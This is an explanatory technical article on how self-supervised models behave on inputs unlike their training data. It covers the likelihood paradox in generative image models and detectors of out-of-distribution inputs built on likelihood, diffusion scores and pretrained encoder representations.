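# How self-supervised AI models handle inputs absent from their training data

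## Self-supervised training and what lies outside it

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. In supervised training, a person attaches an answer to every example ("this photograph shows a dog") and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In self-supervised training, software hides part of each example, the model predicts the hidden part, and the software compares the prediction with the original. Since nobody has to write labels, developers can use as much text, imagery or sensor data as they can gather. Chatbots, many image-recognition systems and the newer AI weather models start this way. Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and they often follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

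Once in use, these models meet inputs that their training data did not contain. What happens then depends partly on what the training rewarded.

### Three training objectives

Every method here has a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. An optimiser, usually a form of gradient descent, adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) step by step to lower the loss.

Language models predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the loss for a text x₁, x₂, … as

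L = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

so that a token costs more the less probability the model gave it. A lecture from Waterloo NLP has a model continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" at probability 0.5, "bench" at 0.3 and "dog" at 0.01. If the original text goes on with "mat", the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, about 0.7. If it goes on with "dog", the loss is about 4.6.

Image models can learn by filling in hidden patches. The masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, divides a picture into 196 squares and hides 75% of them at random, which leaves 49. An encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers (its representation), processes the visible squares. A smaller network then predicts the missing pixels, with the loss

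L = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the m hidden patches, x̂ᵢ is the prediction and xᵢ the original. A pixel of brightness 0.8 that the model predicts as 0.6 adds 0.04. The share of hidden patches has to be high because a single missing square is easy to fill in from its neighbours, without any grasp of the object. When He and colleagues hid 80% and left 39 squares, the model still drew plausible pictures. They also gave it photographs from a collection it had not trained on, and some of the reconstructions were plausible and wrong.

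The third objective is to match two views of one image. In DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, software makes differently cropped, recoloured or blurred versions of a photograph. One version goes to a "student" network and another to a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each network outputs a probability distribution, t for the teacher and s for the student, over a set of categories that have no names, and the loss is

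L = −Σₖ tₖ log sₖ

In an example with three categories, the teacher outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a crop of a dog's head. A student output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the whole dog gives a loss of about 0.68, while (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gives about 2.04. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every picture, and Caron and colleagues prevent this collapse by re-centring and sharpening the teacher's output. SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, prevents it with a contrastive task, in which the network must pick out the matching view of an image from among views of other images, 16,382 of them in the largest batches.

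Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share a colour profile, so a network could match them by colour alone. Adding random colour distortions prevented this. But the designer's choice of distortions also pushes the encoder to disregard certain differences, so an input that is unfamiliar only in those respects may get nearly the same representation as a familiar one.

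Recent encoders combine training objectives. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large image encoder trained without labels. *Growing to See* (2026) gives the public recipe for a smaller version, whose loss is the sum of a view-matching loss, a hidden-patch loss, and 0.1 times a term that keeps the representations spread out.

### Why there is always an output

These losses are all totals or averages over training examples, so two models that agree on every training example have the same loss, however differently they behave on other inputs. The architecture and the optimiser determine how a model behaves on those other inputs. A trained network still produces an output for them, because it is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps that runs on anything in the right format. A language model, for example, assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across its vocabulary for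 any prompt, with none reserved for "unfamiliar" unless someone builds that in.

A curve shows this well. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3, then queried them between −6 and 6. (This is ordinary curve fitting with known answers, but the argument does not depend on where the targets come from.) Inside the interval all three were almost exact. They differed only in the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, and outside the interval that difference took over:

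- ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones alone, continues in a straight line. With a slope of about 6 at the edge, the line is 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 where the true value is 36, and the gap keeps growing.
- Sigmoid, an S-shaped function, flattens out. The two ends of the curve levelled off near 20 and 23.
- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in current language models, stayed closest to the parabola within the window but also ends in straight lines. At x = 200 a GELU network returned about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000.

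None of the networks gave any sign of a problem. As Rocha and colleagues put it, the network "does not fail to answer", because it performs the same operation on inputs far from the training data as on inputs near it.

A ReLU network consists of finitely many straight pieces, so its output must eventually become straight along any direction, but where this happens and which line it follows also depend on the optimiser. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that when gradient descent trains a very wide two-layer network, the prediction along any direction from the origin approaches a particular line, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training range.

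Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner of |x| continues the function with essentially zero error. The network succeeds because its architecture matches the target, which consists of two straight pieces. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell this network from the one that went wrong on x².

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs and product reviews. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, outputs tended to drift towards a constant rather than continue along a straight line. That constant is the best single guess for a model that ignores its input. The researchers attribute the drift to weaker signals in the later layers when inputs are unfamiliar,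 which lets the network's built-in constants dominate the output. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool a model, were among the exceptions.

Researchers disagree about whether this drift is desirable. Kang and colleagues made use of it by training classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, or declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns (1 − 36)/10 = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on its default abstains. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift in some respects more dangerous than runaway linear extrapolation, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion. Whether the drift helps depends largely on whether someone designed the default. Pretraining has no such cautious option, since the best constant guess in next-token prediction is the overall frequency of each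 token. Kang and colleagues' text models classified reviews, so their experiments do not show whether a model that writes text drifts toward its default in the same way.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the kind of inputs found in the training data or some chosen reference set. Most machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the closed-world assumption.

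Researchers classify out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs are similar to it, such as an unseen breed of dog shown to a model trained on other breeds. Far-OOD inputs are plainly different, such as a house number shown to a model trained on animal images.

Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. In covariate shift, familiar content appears in an unfamiliar form. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and also mentions rain heavier than the designers planned for. Semantic shift brings new kinds of content, such as an object from a category missing from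 the training set.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve "OOD" for new classes while others include changes of style, context or domain, so two papers on "OOD detection" can test different things. Self-supervised models complicate the narrower definition because pretraining uses no labels, so a class is "new" only relative to categories that a user supplies afterwards.

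"Absent from the training data" is even harder to define when the data is a large part of the web. At least four different things can be missing.

An exact input can be missing, and for text it nearly always is. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, so almost any long sentence is new, and knowing that it is new is not very informative. A concept can also be missing. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign missing from the data for a car developed for Europe. A combination can be missing even when all its parts are present. Xu and colleagues imagine an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so a model trained on it may make mistakes on camels elsewhere. Finally, a range of values can be missing, such as values of x beyond 3 for the function x².

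Extrapolation has two competing definitions. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) counts a point as extrapolation if it lies outside the region that the training distribution covers. It contrasts this with a rival definition, under which the point must lie outside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing the training points. In an experiment in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), the training points ran from −5 to 5 but skipped the stretch from −1 to 1, so the input 0 is extrapolation under the first definition but not the second.

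Hodge and colleagues point out that a model may fail to learn a rare sign even when it occurs in a few training images. For language models, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between what is inside and outside the training data as blurry, because the training text is so broad. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) maintains that even extremely large models remain bounded by their training data. The two positions are compatible, because a boundary can exist even if nobody can draw it. Absence is easiest to establish when something guarantees it, such as when an event happened after data collection ended or when researchers deliberately removed a category.

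### Performance, warning and recovery

Whether a model performs well on an unfamiliar input, whether anything signals that the input is unfamiliar, and what anyone can do next are separate questions. The network that continued |x| performed perfectly, but nothing signalled that its inputs were unfamiliar. A detector may flag a night-time photograph that the model then classifies correctly. Rocha and colleagues found a sharper mismatch with a rippling wave pattern. For 56.3% of the queries far from the data, the training examples were enough to determine the answer for a model that had recovered the exact rule. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident but wrong answers to those same queries, and warning methods based on distance from the data rated them the most uncertain of all.

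A signal can come from inside the model or from a separate program around it. According to Hodge and colleagues, the signal might prompt a person to step in, the system to switch to a safe fallback, or engineers to collect new data and update the model.

Theorists have shown that under some conditions no training method can learn a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually grade the detectors they do have by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every input an unfamiliarity score and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones by mistake. The curve plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false ones as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area beneath it. Equivalently, AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher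 than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. If three unfamiliar inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC does not reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which can matter more than anything else in practice. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of at least 90%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 95 of them but also flags 4,995 familiar inputs, so fewer than one in fifty of its 5,090 alerts are true. For half the alerts to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a thousand. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify a detector by its false-alarm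 rate at a stated detection rate. When each alert stops a vehicle or calls in a person, that rate determines whether the detector is practical to keep running.

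## An image model that rates unfamiliar pictures as more likely

Some self-supervised models seem to have a built-in way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A generative model learns to produce data like its training data, and many generative models can also compute an input's likelihood, the probability or probability density that the model assigns to it. Training raises the likelihood of the training examples, so an input unlike them should have a low likelihood. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed that a system decline to make a prediction when the input's density is low.

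Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this on two image collections that are easy to tell apart, and got the reverse of what they expected. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Pictures in both collections have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per picture.

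### The 2018 experiment

The main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow converts a picture x into an equally long list of numbers z through a chain of reversible steps, f. Training adjusts the steps so that the training pictures come out looking like random noise from a bell curve. The log-likelihood of a picture is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the resulting noise. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

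Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and reported results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by an image's 3,072 dimensions. A lower number means a more likely picture. The training photographs averaged 3.386, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, and pictures of house numbers 2.389. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between the last two comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number had roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical unseen CIFAR-10 photograph.

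The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd pictures did not cause the reversal. It was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. It also appeared in two quite different kinds of model: a variational autoencoder, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the same result for Glow at about the same time.

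Likelihood did catch some unfamiliar inputs. Random static scored 15.773 bits per dimension, which made it far less likely than any photograph. But a plain grey square scored 0.589, which made it more likely than any training image. A Glow trained on house numbers (SVHN) correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the reversal ran in only one direction. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports an AUROC of 5.5% for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 99.1% with the datasets swapped.

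A detector at 5.5% is worse than no detector for filtering a classifier's inputs. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a later version of PixelCNN and found that a threshold that caught 80% of the house numbers also flagged essentially every CIFAR-10 photograph.

### High density where no samples fall

Part of the explanation is that the model's ratings are probability densities, not probabilities. The probability of landing in a region depends on both its density and its volume, and in 3,072 dimensions differences in volume can outweigh differences in density.

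Suppose a model's distribution is a standard Gaussian, so that each of the 3,072 numbers is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2). The squared distance of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so r is close to √3072, or about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At that distance the exponential is e⁻¹⁵³⁶, while at the centre it is 1. The centre is therefore about 10⁶⁶⁷ times denser, yet the chance of a sample falling near it is negligible.

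Halving the distance from r = 55.4 to r = 27.7 shows why. The density rises by a factor of e¹¹⁵², but the volume of a thin shell falls by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about e²¹²⁹. The inner shell therefore contains about e⁹⁷⁷ times less probability.

Samples fall in what information theorists call the typical set, the points whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the distribution's entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that images of house numbers are like the centre of the Gaussian, where density is high but the model never samples. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything resembling a house number. A similar model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated either.

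This makes the result less paradoxical, but it does not explain why images of house numbers fall in the dense region. Choi, Jang and Alemi also considered typicality and concluded that it was not crucial.

### Smooth pictures and predictable pixels

The house numbers in SVHN are plainer than the photographs of frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have nearly the same average but vary less. The variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

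They worked out what this does to a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every picture. Approximating the log-likelihood around the shared average gives

E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise distribution and the α's depend on the trained weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the approximation favours house numbers whatever the weights are. It is a crude approximation and covers only the simplified model, but it led to a prediction that the researchers could test: reducing the contrast of a picture should raise its likelihood. Fading CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards grey did exactly that.

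Ren and colleagues found a related pattern in a model trained on clothing pictures, where the likelihood had a 0.85 correlation with the share of empty background pixels. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues attributed the problem mainly to the complexity of the input in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019).

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows for the mechanism. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist largely of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixels alone and uses them to shift and rescale the rest:

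y = (x_rest + t(x_kept)) × exp(s(x_kept))

Larger values of s raise the volume term, but they also enlarge the output, which lowers its density under the noise distribution unless the shift t has first cancelled most of the pixel's value. A layer can therefore gain likelihood by accurately predicting the remaining pixels from the ones it kept. In a common design, the kept pixels form a checkerboard, so each remaining pixel has known neighbours, and copying their colour is a good guess in almost any picture. A RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the remaining pixels of handwritten digits well. Pictures of house numbers are especially easy to predict because they have large patches of even colour.

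Removing the neighbours did not solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the layers work on half a picture at a time, the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. Narrowing the networks inside the layers made this harder. With that change, a model trained on clothing rated handwritten digits as less likely than clothing, but a model trained on celebrity faces still rated house numbers as slightly more likely than faces.

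Flows can learn to separate the collections. In another experiment, a flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of the celebrity faces separated the two cleanly, but house numbers, which were in neither set, still scored about as high as CIFAR-10.

The training objective does not prevent a model from rating unfamiliar pictures as more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that any bounded density can be changed to give arbitrarily high values to any finite set of pictures outside the training data, while its values on the training pictures, and therefore its training loss, stay the same.

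### Would a perfect model do better?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that the trouble would remain even if the model reproduced the true density exactly, because a density depends on how the data happen to be encoded. If z = f(x) is a reversible re-encoding of a single number, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

For example, suppose a pixel's brightness x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness is more unusual than another. A file could store x² or √x instead and hold the same information, but the densities would change. With x², a dark pixel of brightness 0.1 has density 5 and a bright one of 0.9 has density 0.56. With √x, the densities are 0.63 and 1.90, so the bright pixel now has the higher density.

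Le Lan and Dinh think no such change of format should affect whether something is judged an anomaly, at least with unlimited data and a perfect model. They proved that re-encoding can give points almost any ranking by density. One re-encoding makes the density flat, so a typicality test cannot flag anything either. Others swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

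Other researchers blame poor fit. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar pictures do not overlap, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give pictures of house numbers zero density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every picture possible, so researchers should not assume this separation.

For these two collections, poor fit looks like the better explanation. A perfect model of animal and vehicle photographs, working on ordinary pixels, would give house numbers very little density even with some noise, whereas the actual flows gave them more density than they gave the photographs. But better optimisation would not obviously fix this. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a model gets the best possible score on the training objective by putting all its density on the training pictures, and such a model would also reject new CIFAR-10 photographs.

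The case against likelihood is stronger when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far below zero assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 92%. It does better only because the unfamiliar data happen to be centred above the familiar data. If they were centred on −2 instead, it would do far worse than guessing.

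### Repairs to the likelihood

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M pictures it computes

| −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training set, and flags the batch if the result is larger than nearly all the values that held-out familiar pictures produce. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches.

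Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The test also cannot distinguish collections with similar likelihoods. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 matched the expected average even more closely than unseen faces did. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 categories, even at M = 150.

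Ren and colleagues instead tried to cancel the part of the likelihood that comes from generic background. They trained a second model on copies of the training data in which they had replaced some of the values at random, usually 10–20% of them. This destroys much of the content but keeps the general statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the second model, and a low score marks an input as unfamiliar. If both models rate plain background about equally, it drops out of the difference. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. The method also helped, though less, on short DNA sequences from bacteria that scientists discovered only after the training cutoff, where the AUROC went from 62.6% to 75.5%.

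Unlike plain density, this ratio does not change when the data is re-encoded. But Le Lan and Dinh note that the background model is a guess about what anomalies look like. Ren and colleagues used greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures as sample anomalies to help choose the amount of corruption for the image test. The result also depends heavily on the model. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) includes a table, compiled largely from earlier results, in which the likelihood ratio on Glow has an AUROC of only 6.4% for the same pair.

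Serrà and colleagues corrected for complexity directly, using an ordinary image compressor. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits, and a high score marks an input as unfamiliar. At the average rates in the 2018 experiment, Glow needs about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,300 for a house number. Suppose the compressor needs 15,000 and 9,000. The scores are then −4,400 and −1,700, so the house number correctly comes out as the stranger of the two. Serrà and colleagues read the score as another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model, and it needs no tuning.

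The correction reached 95.0% on the original pair in the table from Barkley and colleagues. Applied to the likelihood of a diffusion model, a newer type of model, it reached 92.1% on that pair, but only 8.0% when the pair was reversed, with house numbers as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. House numbers got the higher unfamiliarity score in both cases, so the correction had replaced a bias towards simple pictures with a bias against them.

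### Scores from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, learn to remove noise from pictures. This teaches them the "score", which is the direction of change that would raise a slightly noisy picture's log density fastest, together with how steep that rise is. They can also compute a picture's likelihood, which takes about 1,000 runs of the network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, this likelihood tends to be higher for the unfamiliar pictures, giving an AUROC of 9.1%. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can also fail badly at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

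Newer methods measure the shape of the density around a picture rather than its likelihood. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the geometry of the path a picture follows as the model moves it towards pure noise. Each step depends on the one before, and the version in the comparison uses ten steps.

SCOPED, from Barkley and colleagues, needs only one or two noise levels. It computes

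T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

where s is the score and κ is the curvature, a measure of how quickly the score changes around x. For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions this reduces to r²/3072. It equals 1 at the typical distance of 55.4 and 0 at the centre, so the ratio exposes exactly the point that a plain likelihood rates highest. Real pictures do not give such a tidy value. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute T for a set of familiar pictures and flag values that are rare among them, whether high or low.

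Neither method needs a model trained on the familiar pictures. In the comparison, both used a single diffusion model trained on celebrity faces, and used the familiar pictures only to calibrate the scores.

The table gives AUROCs from that comparison, with the familiar collection first in each heading. MSMA, an earlier method from 2020, also uses scores at several noise levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, then SVHN | SVHN, then CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 |
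|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 9.1% | 99.0% | 52.1% |
| The same, corrected for complexity | 92.1% | 8.0% | 51.9% |
| Typicality test | 87.0% | 97.0% | 54.8% |
| MSMA | 95.7% | 97.6% | 61.5% |
| DiffPath | 91.0% | 93.9% | 59.0% |
| SCOPED | 81.4% | 97.1% | 47.7% |

DiffPath and SCOPED do well in both directions on the original pair, which the plain likelihood never did, but MSMA is more accurate than either in both directions. SCOPED's main advantage is that it needs little computation. Its accuracy also depends on the noise level. Choosing the best level for each pair of collections would raise it from 81.4% to 96.4%, but that requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar pictures will be. Barkley and colleagues note that DiffPath's developers tuned their settings on unfamiliar test collections, which probably inflates its figures.

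Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that the outline of an unfamiliar digit remained visible in the "noise" that a flow made from it. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a detector based on a similar observation. It tests whether a single picture's noise looks random, lets the user set the false-alarm rate, and avoids the likelihood's bias towards simple pictures.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs each picture before computing its likelihood, more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar examples. Familiar pictures then rate as more likely than unfamiliar ones, as expected. This still happens when the flow model receives only noise in place of the picture, which suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored examples.

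The last column of the table is the hardest test because CIFAR-100 photographs resemble CIFAR-10 photographs in texture and contrast and differ mainly in what they depict. SCOPED does slightly worse than guessing on that pair. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) computed the same ratio on a large pretrained encoder's representations instead of on pixels, and the AUROC for that pair rose to 96.9%.

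## Using a pretrained encoder to spot unfamiliar inputs

Detectors that work on pixels struggle to tell the lamps in CIFAR-100 from the frogs in CIFAR-10. A detector can do better by comparing the representations that a pretrained encoder produces. DINO encoders, which learn by matching views of the same photograph, tend to give similar representations to pictures of similar things. The encoder's weights don't have to change, so a developer who already uses an encoder for another task can add a detector on top.

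### Distance from a reference set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference set of inputs that count as familiar, such as the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and run them through the encoder to get their representations z₁, …, z_N.
2. Fit a description of where those representations lie.
3. Encode each new input and score how far it is from that description.
4. Find the score that, say, 95% of held-out familiar inputs stay below, and flag anything above it. This accepts a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs.

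One simple description consists of a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the representation varies and which numbers vary together. In their 2026 study of pretrained encoders, Barkley and colleagues compute

μ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ + λI

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, 0.0001, that keeps C invertible. S is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures distance in units of the reference set's own spread, so a step in a direction where familiar inputs vary a lot counts for little.

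The nearest-neighbour method keeps all the reference representations and skips the summary. Its score is

Sₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference representation to z.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose two dogs have the representations (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and two trucks have (3, 1) and (3, −1). The mean is (0, 0), the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two directions do not vary together. Ignoring λ, the Mahalanobis score is x²/9 + y², and each of the four reference points scores 2. Four new inputs score as follows, with k = 1:

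| New input | Plain distance from the mean | Mahalanobis score | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 3.6 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the mean, but the Mahalanobis score marks only (0, 3) as unfamiliar. It wrongly gives (0, 0) the lowest possible score, even though that point lies in the empty gap between dogs and trucks. The nearest-neighbour distance correctly flags (0, 0) as unfamiliar. So does an older form of the Mahalanobis method, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. It computes a separate mean for each class and scores the distance to the closest one, but it needs labelled reference images.

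### From fine-tuned encoders to frozen ones

For some years the best results on near-OOD images came from encoders fine-tuned with labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, a pair on which the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large labelled collection, fine-tuned it to classify CIFAR-100, and applied the class-wise Mahalanobis score, which raised the AUROC to 96%. They also sorted the images by hand as a rough human comparison and got 96%.

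Self-supervised pretraining did less well than pretraining with labels at the time. A DINO encoder fine-tuned in the same way reached 88.8%. Fort and colleagues compared it with a label-pretrained model, whose fine-tuning they stopped early so that the two classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. The label-pretrained model reached 93.1%.

Barkley and colleagues got close to the 2021 record with no labels and no fine-tuning. Their detector, ReSCOPED, reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the same pair using a frozen "large" DINOv3 encoder. It applies the score-to-curvature ratio from their earlier pixel-based method to representations. It needs a small diffusion model, with about 8 million weights, that takes two minutes to train on one graphics processor.

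The experiments cover 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task, 51 on images and 8 on text. The harder image tasks use 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web photographs, as the reference set. The unfamiliar images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of objects that resemble ImageNet classes but don't belong to them. The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3, with the reference set named first.

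| Collections | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, then SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| | ReSCOPED | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200, then SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200, then NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
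| | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

On the ImageNet tasks, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small encoder to 3.7 with the base one and 0.5 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that with a strong enough encoder, the choice of detector hardly matters. They tested only two detectors in this way, though, and house numbers became slightly harder to detect as DINOv3 grew. With the Mahalanobis score, the base-sized DINOv2 also beat the newer base-sized DINOv3 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, by 95.2% to 92.3%.

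The same method works on text. A language model computes a representation of each token in a prompt, and the average of these can serve as a representation of the whole prompt. Barkley and colleagues tested this on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside what the assistant supports. Both detectors had an AUROC of about 90% with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Since the check can run before the model generates its first word, a developer could use it to refuse an out-of-scope request or send it to another system.

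Scale mattered less on a second text task, which used film reviews as the reference set and other kinds of text as the unfamiliar inputs. There the Mahalanobis score reached 96.5% with BERT, a much older and smaller model, and 95.1% with Qwen3-4B.

### Unfamiliar to the reference set, not to the encoder

These scores measure an input's distance from the reference set, not whether the input was absent from the encoder's training data. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, which almost certainly included house numbers, lamps and most of the other things treated as unfamiliar in the tests. A developer can also change the reference set without changing the encoder. With the same frozen encoder, ReSCOPED picks out CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar when CIFAR-100 is the reference set, and vice versa.

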